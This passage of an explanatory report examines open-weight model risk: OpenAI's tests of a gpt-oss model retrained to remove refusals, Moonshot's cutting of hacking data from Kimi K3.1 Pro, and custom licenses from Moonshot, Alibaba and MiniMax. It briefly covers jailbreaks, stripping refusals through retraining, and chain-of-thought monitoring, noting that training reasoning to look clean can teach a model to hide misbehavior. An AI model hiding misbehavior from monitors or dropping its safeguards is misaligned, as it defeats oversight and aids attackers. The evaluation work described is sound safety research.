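The retrained model was better at answering questions from text than at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave this as a reason for rating it below High. OpenAI added that the model reads only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where scientists often have to judge a problem by looking at it.

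For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, biologists wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and added errors to them, so a model could not have memorized the answers from the internet.

OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. In the paper, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. The paper's figures come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

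The comparison with o3 supports OpenAI's conclusion only if the company rated o3 correctly. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, a model slightly weaker than o3 might be too.

### Results in cybersecurity

The first set of cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into deliberately vulnerable software and recover hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, with twelve attempts allowed per challenge. The retraining seemed to help slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error.

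A second set used five simulated networks, where a model had to combine several steps into a complete attack. No model succeeded unaided. The paper suggests that some succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that hints didn't help.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that retraining had little effect because the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing, and because it rarely found anything useful on the web. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security.

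This made the result less reassuring for later models. Developers were working to make models better at long tasks with tools, for commercial reasons. A model that improved at such tasks could also become better at hacking, even if nobody trained it to hack.

An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this was feasible for a well-funded group privately searching published code for flaws, but that so many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

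### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of the models people can already download. If an equally capable open model exists, withholding a new one does little to stop an attacker.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran separate tests in which the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than R1 with web browsing. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, so it added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

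The results varied more by benchmark than this conclusion suggests. The retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than R1 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

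Only gpt-oss was retrained, so the other models' scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them. This makes the comparison cautious, because gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller if the others had been retrained too.

A larger problem is that marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each could argue that its release made little difference, but together they would have raised the score by 30 points. The researchers warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold serves as a check on absolute risk if the company applies it regardless of what competitors have published.

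### Outside review and the limits of the test

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model had not reached High. The company also showed an early draft and some unpublished details to SecureBio, the AI evaluation organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

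In response to the review, OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench and added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures. When choosing among repeated answers, it declined to use a stronger method for every test, because it expected little improvement.

The testing still had some weaknesses. The researchers had relatively little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Most biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Some cybersecurity scores had margins of error several points wide, which makes close comparisons unreliable.

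The tests are good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was unlikely to give attackers a major new capability in August 2025, but they don't show that later open models would be equally safe.

### Where the license fits

OpenAI says in the first sentence of the model card's introduction that the models are available under the Apache license and the usage policy, but it does not credit either with reducing risk. Wallace and colleagues also do not rely on license terms in their assessment.

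The test assumes an attacker who has already decided to misuse the model, so a license ban would not have changed any score. OpenAI could believe that bans influence ordinary businesses and still have no reason to discuss them in a worst-case estimate.

Meta treated its license terms as some protection against misuse when it cited Llama 2's banned uses to a US agency. The agency had asked about areas such as health care and criminal justice, where many users are hospitals and public bodies with lawyers. A ban is more likely to work on such users than on the attacker in OpenAI's test.

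OpenAI uses written rules when it can enforce them, as it did when it closed the account behind the Dean Phillips bot. It could still have listed banned uses for gpt-oss to show what it would not tolerate, but it could not have enforced the list by closing accounts.

The difference also affects how capable a model OpenAI can offer. In July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Its framework allows the launch of a High model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI can monitor a hosted model for dangerous requests and strengthen its filters after launch. An open model rated High would need safeguards that still worked against an attacker who could retrain it.

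### Safeguards for people who run the model honestly

Most people who download a model are not trying to build a weapon. A school that runs gpt-oss as a homework assistant, for example, wants the model to refuse dangerous requests and has no reason to retrain it to comply, so OpenAI's built-in refusals are useful.

OpenAI found that both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini, one of its hosted models, at refusing forbidden requests and resisting known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They were worse than o4-mini at following the deployer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with those instructions. If a school told the model never to reveal the answers to a test, a student might have a better chance of getting them out of gpt-oss than out of o4-mini.

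OpenAI warned that some businesses using gpt-oss would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. They can retrain gpt-oss to resist attacks they encounter and monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI deliberately did not train the models to keep problematic content out of this reasoning, because that can teach a model to hide misbehavior. The reasoning may therefore contain false or offensive material, and OpenAI advises against showing it to users unfiltered.

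Developers can also use a separate model to check requests and answers. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. Each deployer writes its own policy in ordinary language, and the model checks whether text violates it. A school, for example, could ban answers to current test questions. Deployers can change their policies without retraining the main model.

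Apache 2.0 does not require deployers to use such a classifier or keep the model's refusals. A license could require both, much as Meta's Llama 3.2 policy forbids removing safety measures. Such a term might make careless businesses more careful, but it would not stop a criminal from running the model without the classifier.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that an attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and an attacker just has to get it to answer.

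In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested training-data filtering on small models they trained from scratch. Removing text related to biological threats made the models much more resistant to later retraining on the subject, without noticeably harming their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss as well, especially to remove hazardous biological knowledge. It also roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. Because the two models performed similarly on general tests, the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not.

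The reduction in biology data therefore seems to have achieved little. This isn't strong evidence against filtering, because halving the amount of general biology data is quite different from removing the most dangerous documents. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could train gpt-oss on the removed documents, which they list as one way they may have underestimated the risk.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

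Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June.

Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

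Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the removal of hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A model had three attempts to exploit each flaw well enough to run any code it chose. Constantin (2026) gives Moonshot's scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

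| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Exploiting a flaw probably depends largely on general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better in biology, because a developer can remove specialized knowledge about dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at most things customers pay for.

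These scores also describe the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with the weights could train it on the missing kind of material, and the scores don't show how much capability that would restore. OpenAI's approach, retraining the model the way an attacker might, would have provided better evidence.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then ran the model in three new simulated networks. Its report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Kimi did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest network.

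In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's tests could complete a simulated attack unaided. The British tests used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, in late 2026 a developer could no longer assume that open models were too weak at hacking to matter.

### How far behind is safe enough

Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to Maier, the company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

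This standard is looser than OpenAI's comparison with other open models. Suppose the best open model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 90%. A developer could publish an open model that solves 85% without extending the absolute frontier, but it would give anyone with suitable computers a far more capable tool than they could previously download. Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, the same model would need further analysis and approval from an ethics committee because it exceeds the best open-weight model.

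The comparison with closed models also leaves out the controls around them. A company hosting a model that can break into a bank can look for suspicious requests and stop serving the user. An attacker can avoid those controls once an equally capable open model is available. The AI Security Institute tracks how far open models lag behind closed ones to warn when a capability will become available without those controls. In July 2026 it estimated the lag in offensive cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

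Moonshot replied that open models help defenders too. An organization can use one to inspect its own software, including old programs that security experts rarely review, without sending confidential code to another company. Moonshot also argued that these capabilities should spread gradually. A delay of a few months would help most if defenders used that time to find and fix flaws with the closed models. Owners of old, neglected software are the least likely to manage this.

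Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expected low capability to stop being a sufficient defense. They wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested developing models that are hard to retrain for particular dangerous tasks, and investing in society's defenses against biological and cyber attacks.

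## Licenses that charge large companies but rarely forbid misuse

Custom licenses came back in 2026, mostly as a way to collect revenue. Between April and August, three Chinese developers (MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Alibaba) released strong models under their own licenses. The main new terms were revenue conditions for large companies, and only MiniMax also listed forbidden uses.

The largest open-weight models are too big for most customers to run, so customers pay a hosting company for access. Under an MIT license, the hosting company can keep all of that income, which was a commercial problem for all three developers. Huxiu compares the new licenses to those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, software companies that have changed their open licenses since 2018 because cloud companies were hosting their products without paying them.

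### The Kimi K3 License, clause by clause

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The license in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* opens much like the MIT License. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model "without restriction", subject to the numbered sections that follow.

Section 1 requires people to keep the copyright and permission notices, as the MIT License does. It adds that their use "must comply with applicable laws and regulations", which is the license's only limit on conduct. The license doesn't specify which country's laws apply, name a court or provide for termination if a user breaks the law.

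Section 2 contains the main revenue condition. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling API access to K3 that lets customers send any request they like clearly meets this definition.

The definition excludes services that only relay requests to models that other companies host, and end-user products in which the model only powers particular features, such as a tax program with a button that explains a form.

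A company that runs a Model as a Service business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All their revenue counts, not just revenue from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling model access would not reach the threshold, while a cloud company earning billions could reach it on its first day of offering K3.

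A company that meets both tests needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". A cloud company that already sells access to other models would therefore need one even to put K3 in a shopping assistant for the public, while a retailer with the same revenue but no Model as a Service business would not.

**Section 3** requires a commercial product or service that uses K3 to prominently show the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Section 2 also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to a whole corporate group's annual revenue, while section 3's applies to one product's monthly revenue, which comes to $240 million a year.

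Section 4 exempts internal use from both conditions, as long as the company doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to anyone outside. A bank could use K3 to summarize its own files without signing anything. Section 4 also exempts people who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners", which are hosting companies Moonshot has approved. Section 5 disclaims warranties and liability.

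The July 2025 license for Kimi K2 was much shorter. Moonshot AI (2025) called it a "Modified MIT License" and made one change to the MIT terms, a display requirement with the same thresholds of 100 million users or $20 million a month. The license did not require hosting companies to sign an agreement or users to obey the law. Moonshot added a conduct rule in K3's license, but it only requires what the law already does.

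Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the new license is no longer labeled a modified MIT license, and credited Moonshot with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" rather than "open source".

### Alibaba's two licenses for Qwen3.8

Alibaba released the weights of two Qwen3.8 models under different licenses in August 2026. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that the smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, has the Apache 2.0 license. The larger model, with 2.4 trillion, has a custom Qwen3.8-Max license.

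The custom license resembles Moonshot's but sets the threshold at $50 million over 12 months. It also covers a second kind of business, the "AI work assistant", mainly a product for programming or office work. Internal use is exempt. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the license as similar to MIT with an attribution requirement. None of these accounts mentions a list of forbidden uses.

The work-assistant clause protects Alibaba's own products. According to Huxiu, the license lists two of them, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples of work assistants. Huxiu interprets the clause to mean that Alibaba doesn't mind what most people build with Qwen, but doesn't want a rival to use its best weights to compete with Qoder for free. A coding assistant built on K3 probably wouldn't fall under Moonshot's condition, because K3's definition leaves out such end-user products, but the same assistant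 built on Qwen3.8-Max would need a license once its maker's group passed $50 million.

Qwen says this is the first time it has published the weights of a Max-class model; Alibaba had previously kept such models on its own servers. Forkast is therefore only partly right to portray the license as a retreat from Apache 2.0. Alibaba reserved image input and built-in tools for the hosted version, so the downloadable model handles only text.

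On 26 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next design, under a third set of terms, the Qwen Community License 1.0. This was less than two weeks after the 27-billion-parameter model came out, according to the release date eWeek gives. A user posted the license's full text on Qwen's Hugging Face page, in a discussion titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?"

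The Community License requires all hosting companies and makers of work assistants, whatever their revenue, to get a separate license before using the model commercially. A two-person start-up selling access to the model would need permission just as Microsoft would. The condition therefore looks more like protection against competitors than a charge on large companies. The display requirement does have thresholds, the same as Moonshot's.

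The definition of a work assistant excludes single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for fields other than coding and office work, and assistants that are only a feature of another product. Two of the exempt examples, a shopping assistant and a map assistant, are Alibaba's own products.

The Community License covers business models in detail but has very few rules on conduct. Users must obey the law and must not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and both duties appear at the end of the disclaimer of liability. The license does not mention weapons, fraud, harassment or children.

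### MiniMax kept its list

MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, shows that a company can charge for commercial use and forbid misuse in the same document. Its license for the M2.5 model, dated 13 February 2026, allowed commercial use without special permission but listed nine forbidden uses, including any military purpose, harassment, harmful disinformation and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights (MiniMax, 2026). Most of the nine closely match DeepSeek's old list. If a user broke the terms, MiniMax could end the license and require the user to delete the model. Disputes went to arbitration in Singapore.

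In April, MiniMax released M2.7 with a very different license. Nobody could use the model commercially without written authorization, whatever their revenue, and commercial users also had to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". An appendix listed five forbidden uses:

- generating or spreading content that the law prohibits
- supporting "any military purpose"
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading false or misleading information with intent to cause harm
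- promoting discrimination or hate speech.

Users objected at once, in a thread on MiniMax's Hugging Face page. The first question was whether someone who used M2.7 to write a commercial program needed permission. The license defined commercial use so broadly that nobody could be sure. One user imagined a hobbyist who fixes a Linux graphics driver with M2.7. If Linux accepted the fix, it would end up on Google's and Amazon's servers, and the hobbyist might have broken the license. Another user liked the model but was considering alternatives "just to be sure".

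Several people were also angry that MiniMax had called the license a "modified MIT license", although it banned the commercial use that MIT allows. Users found that MiniMax had replaced more generous terms with these about six hours before the public release.

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied that the name was a poor choice and that he had already changed it. He said people at the company had disagreed about whether to release the weights at all, and that this license was the best result he could get. He warned that a mass backlash would make it harder for him to argue for the next release.

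According to an explanation that a user quoted in the thread, MiniMax set the commercial terms because some hosting companies had run its models badly, for example by compressing them too much, and customers blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Users replied that trademark law was a better tool, because MiniMax could let anyone host the model but stop careless hosts from using its name.

The forbidden uses drew much less attention. One user pointed out that the military ban conflicts with the GPL. Another noted that the five bans applied even to personal use, which Lee had described as having "no strings attached". Nearly everyone else wrote about money and what counted as commercial. A thread on Hugging Face attracts developers, so this is decent evidence of what bothered them, but it doesn't show whether the bans prevented harm.

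MiniMax then revised the license, adding a section that expressly permits personal use free of charge, including running the model at home to write code and develop applications, as well as noncommercial research and teaching by nonprofits and universities (MiniMax, 2026). The revision did not clearly settle the hobbyist's problem, because the hobbyist's fix starts as a personal project and only later enters a commercial product. Commercial use still required authorization, and the five bans remained.

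The license for M3, which MiniMax released in June, was looser. A business can now use the model commercially if it displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and sends the company one email. It needs written authorization only if the products or services that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year. This measure is narrower than Moonshot's, which counts everything a corporate group earns. But M3's terms are stricter for small firms, as TMTPost points out. A bakery that puts M3 in its ordering app has to display the name and notify MiniMax, while K3 would require neither.

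Users thanked MiniMax for listening, though one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. MiniMax changed the terms that developers had complained about, but the list of forbidden uses in its M3 license is word for word the same as in M2.7's.

The bans had nevertheless become weaker since February. MiniMax had cut the list from nine items to five, dropping the bans on harassment, misuse of personal information and automated decisions, and the general ban on breaking the law. It had also dropped the clauses on termination and arbitration. The M2.7 and M3 licenses include the commercial terms among the numbered conditions on permission to use the model, but put the bans after the disclaimer, in an appendix that begins "You agree you will not use". An American court could easily read the commercial terms as conditions and the bans as promises, which are harder to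 enforce if the user never agreed to them.

| License | Who needs permission for commercial use | Who must display the model's name | Forbidden uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting companies whose group earns over $20 million a year | Same as K2 | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting companies and makers of work assistants whose group earns over $50 million a year | Attribution required | None reported |
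| Qwen Community 1.0 | All hosting companies and makers of work assistants | Same as K2 | None |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Everyone | All commercial users | Five |
| MiniMax M3 | Those whose products using M3 earn over $20 million a year | All commercial users | Five |

### Why MiniMax's video model excludes whole territories

The license for MiniMax's H3, a model that generates video, restricts by territory, withholding permission in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* explains that the company is fighting a copyright lawsuit with major Hollywood studios over AI-generated video in the United States. In the other three territories, it considers the rules on such video, including people's likenesses, too unsettled.

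MiniMax still sells API access to H3 everywhere, including in the excluded territories. It says it can enforce safeguards on its own servers, such as protections against misuse involving minors, but not once people have the weights. OpenAI relied on the same distinction when it assessed gpt-oss, but MiniMax drew a different conclusion and used the license to keep the weights out of the places where it was most likely to face legal trouble.

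The exclusion also covers the model's outputs. Atlas Cloud quotes a clause that prohibits using or displaying H3's outputs outside the permitted territory, though the company sells hosted access to AI models and so has an interest in making the downloadable version look risky. Under that clause, an advertiser could lawfully generate a video in Singapore but breach the license by showing it in Berlin.

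Organizations in the excluded territories can apply for a license if they commit to suitable safeguards. According to the official answers, MiniMax reviews each applicant's plans first. But Lee told one user in the same thread that applicants would get access automatically. Another user asked how MiniMax would verify anyone's promises and predicted that only companies would respect the exclusion, because nothing stops individuals from downloading the file.

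MiniMax also charges for H3. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) explains that businesses need a paid license to run H3 on their own hardware, while subscribers to Comfy's cloud service already have commercial rights to what they generate. The territorial exclusions bring in no money directly, and they don't target misuse, since they apply equally to someone making illegal videos and someone making a birthday greeting in an excluded country.

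### Three users under three licenses

Suppose a fraudster, a defense contractor and a large cloud company each download DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.7. The fraudster uses them to write phishing messages on a private computer. The contractor uses them to build a program that lawfully helps an army choose targets. No company in the contractor's corporate group sells access to models. The cloud company offers all three models to its customers through an API.

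| User | DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT) | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Doesn't breach the license | Breaches the duty to obey the law | Breaches the ban on harmful false information |
| Defense contractor | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Large cloud company | Allowed | Needs an agreement | Needs written authorization |

The fraudster is committing a crime in all three cases. Under the Kimi and MiniMax licenses, the fraudster also breaches the license terms, so Moonshot or MiniMax might be able to sue, but the breach gives the police no new grounds to act. The fraudster has probably also broken M2.7's rule on commercial use, since the license defines commercial use to include use intended mainly for "monetary compensation".

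MiniMax's license is the only one that prohibits the contractor's program because of what it does. Moonshot's K3 license would at most require the contractor to display "Kimi K3" on the targeting screen, and only if the program earns more than $20 million a month. That license is stricter for a cloud company whose customers write marketing copy than for a company that builds weapons systems.

In practice, the fraudster would ignore the licenses. The contractor's lawyers would probably tell it to avoid M2.7, but it could use V4-Pro instead, so MiniMax's license would keep M2.7 out of the project without stopping the project. The cloud company would have to either negotiate with Moonshot and MiniMax or offer only V4-Pro.

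### Why a cloud company can't hide

Cloud companies have to advertise a model by name to sell access to it, so Moonshot can easily find out which of them are using K3 and how. It could not easily learn the same about a fraudster. On the day Willison wrote about K3's weights, seven hosting companies were already offering the model on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

Companies can disclose less about a model inside their own product, but others may still identify it. In March 2026, reports emerged that the software company Cursor had built its new coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot replied in a statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The parties were all businesses that Moonshot could identify and, if necessary, sue.

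A cloud company would also struggle to argue that it never agreed to the terms, since its lawyers would normally review a license before it sold a product worth millions of dollars. Moonshot could also prove its loss more easily, because it sells agreements to hosting companies and a court could base its estimate on what others had paid. A cloud company has the money to pay such a judgment and can't shut down and reopen under another name.

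In one respect, though, a ban on fraud may be easier to enforce under American law than a charge for hosting a model. Henderson and Lemley argued that developers probably have no copyright in their weights, and that courts are most likely to enforce contract terms that have little to do with copying. A ban on fraud is such a term. A charge for hosting a model is much closer to a charge for copying it, so a cloud company could argue that Moonshot was using a contract to claim a right it lacks under copyright law. Moonshot could answer that a contract binds only those who accept it, an argument some federal courts have found persuasive.

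The cloud company may still prefer to pay, because it wants things from Moonshot that it can't download. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, said the paid partnership included help running the models efficiently and early access to the next generation, according to Huxiu. A hosting company that refused to pay could lose that access and be months behind its competitors when the next Kimi model came out. A fraudster who already has a good enough model has no business relationship with Moonshot to protect.

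This leverage has limits. A host that objects to the terms can promote DeepSeek's models, which carry no charge. A small host might also try to serve K3 undetected under another name, but a company that small may well fall below the threshold.

### The revenue-sharing talks

In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, a Reuters report of 26 August. The talks were at an early stage, and the three companies declined to comment.

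The 30% figure isn't in the license. As TMTPost explains, a company that passes $20 million only has to negotiate, and the share depends on the deal. At K3's July price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 and leave the cloud company $10.50 for computers, staff and profit.

Even with a willing partner, the two sides have to agree on how much K3 earned. A small hosting company that sells model access by the token can calculate this easily. Large cloud companies sell annual contracts that bundle many services at a discount, and K3 might be a minor part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Moonshot would want to check how many tokens the cloud company had sold, while the cloud company would have to protect its customers' data. Reuters' sources said the unresolved issues included the revenue split, data access and how to audit token use.

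Politics could also prevent a deal. US officials have accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model to build K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

In July, Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced a smaller agreement to share revenue with Moonshot, without disclosing the split. Sources told Reuters that some smaller cloud platforms had signed similar agreements, and that Alibaba was seeking them with major users of its own new model.

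It is unclear how much the licenses have earned. Huxiu found no significant income from them in any company's published accounts as of late August. Few Chinese companies reach the thresholds. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as the country's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well under half of Moonshot's limit. In China the conditions mainly affect very large companies such as Baidu and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

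These agreements could also help prevent misuse, because a developer that approves its hosts could require them to monitor customers' accounts for fraud or hacking. Moonshot has shown some concern about misuse by removing hacking material from the training of its later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the reported negotiations over K3 are about money and data, and the license doesn't require hosts to meet any safety standard to become certified partners.

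## What dropping a restriction reveals about its value

DeepSeek and Google stopped banning harmful uses of their new models, and it is tempting to conclude that both had found the bans useless. That conclusion depends on two premises:

1. The developers dropped their use restrictions.
2. They would have kept any restriction they thought useful for safety.

If both premises are true, the developers didn't think the restrictions useful for safety.

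Only DeepSeek and Google fit the first premise, because Alibaba and Mistral gave up terms that mostly protected their income, and OpenAI had no earlier list of use restrictions to drop.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. A company that didn't think a restriction was useful may have judged it useless, or may never have checked. DeepSeek took most of its license from a template, and neither company mentioned trying to find out whether its bans had changed anyone's behavior. A company that did check could still have been wrong.

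The bigger problem is the premise that developers keep any restriction they think is useful. A ban on fraud mainly benefits potential victims, while the developer loses the customers the ban drives away, so a developer might drop a ban it considers useful.

### What a developer gains and loses

In a simple model, a restriction prevents *H* dollars of harm and costs the developer *C* dollars in lost business. Without the restriction, the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm itself, through lawsuits, a damaged reputation or its own concern for the victims. The developer keeps the restriction only if *s* × *H* is greater than *C*.

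All the numbers in this table are invented. The developer bears 5% of any harm.

| Case | Harm prevented | Developer's share | Business lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful ban, few permissive rivals | $10 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | Keep |
| Useful ban, many permissive rivals | $10 million | $0.5 million | $3 million | Drop |
| Useless ban, many permissive rivals | $0 | $0 | $3 million | Drop |
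| Extremely useful ban, many permissive rivals | $100 million | $5 million | $3 million | Keep |

When a ban costs $3 million in lost business, the developer drops it whether it prevents $10 million of harm or none. Someone who sees only the new license can't tell how much harm the ban prevented. The decision shows only that the developer expected the ban to prevent less than *C*/*s*, or $60 million, of harm.

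A developer can also drop a ban without changing its mind about safety. The ban prevents the same harm in the first two rows, but the developer loses more business by keeping it once customers can get similar models under the MIT License, as they could by late 2025.

Dropping a ban is some evidence that it was useless, because developers have no reason to keep useless bans that drive away customers. An observer might think a ban equally likely to be useful or useless, and expect developers to drop every useless ban and 80% of the useful ones. After seeing a developer drop the ban, that observer should raise the probability that it was useless from 50% to about 56%.

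Permissive rivals also reduce the amount of harm a restriction prevents, which the model treats as fixed. If one company bans military use, a defense contractor can choose another company's model. A developer might therefore believe that its own ban prevents almost nothing, but that the same ban would do some good if every developer adopted it.

### Comparing the explanations with the record

A developer might drop a list of forbidden uses for at least five reasons, and each leads to different expectations about what else the developer would do.

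| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The bans had no safety value | Developers leave them out even where they cost nothing |
| The bans cost too much business | Developers talk about convenience, and keep bans where customers tolerate them |
| The bans duplicated existing law | Developers drop bans on crimes but keep bans on lawful conduct |
| Other safety measures replaced them | New measures appear at about the time the bans disappear |
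| The bans mainly served reputation or limited liability | Developers write bans that look responsible but make little effort to enforce them |

**No safety value.** Google made the most direct statement by any of the five developers about the safety value of use restrictions when it released the first Gemma models in February 2024. *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) said that an open-source license gives users "full creative autonomy", but that in malicious hands "the lack of restrictions can raise risks". *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma* (Kahn, 2024) reported that Jeanine Banks, a Google vice president, said Gemma's terms would prohibit programmers from using it for nefarious purposes.

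Google at least presented its use restrictions as useful for safety, but it didn't claim that they did much. It described licensing as only one part of its approach, alongside evaluations and technical tools, and didn't estimate how much misuse the terms would prevent. It was also promoting a model with restrictions at the time, so it had a reason to praise them. In 2026, Google listed autonomy first among its reasons for adopting Apache 2.0 and didn't mention malicious users. It didn't withdraw its earlier warning or explain what had changed.

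The evidence best supports the explanation that companies dropped use restrictions because they were losing business. DeepSeek and Google both gave developers' convenience as a reason, and Google kept use restrictions on its models for medical developers, who are used to legal review.

Contractor and colleagues, who proposed these licenses and believed restrictions were useful, also expected developers to have trouble with them. They called adoption perhaps the most significant challenge for behavioral licensing. They cited research on open-source software which found that permissive licenses attract more contributions, and that people may abandon competing projects with stricter terms.

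Some customers prefer restrictions. A French government center that advises on digital regulation favors very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage", as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) note in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. Such customers would make a ban less of a disadvantage to the developer, but DeepSeek and Google evidently didn't think there were enough of them.

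Duplication of existing law may explain why some restrictions seemed unimportant, but it can't explain why DeepSeek dropped its whole list. A developer could agree with Stallman that a ban on fraud adds little to the law. But DeepSeek also dropped its bans on military work and on fully automated decisions that damage people's rights, both of which are often legal. Nor does duplication always lead developers to leave a term out. Moonshot and OpenAI wrote a duty to obey the law into their terms, though no term duplicates the law more completely.

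Google was already using other safety measures when it still banned some uses of Gemma. In 2024, it wrote that it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because fewer safeguards work on open models. The evaluations covered cyberattack, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and whether a model could copy itself without help.

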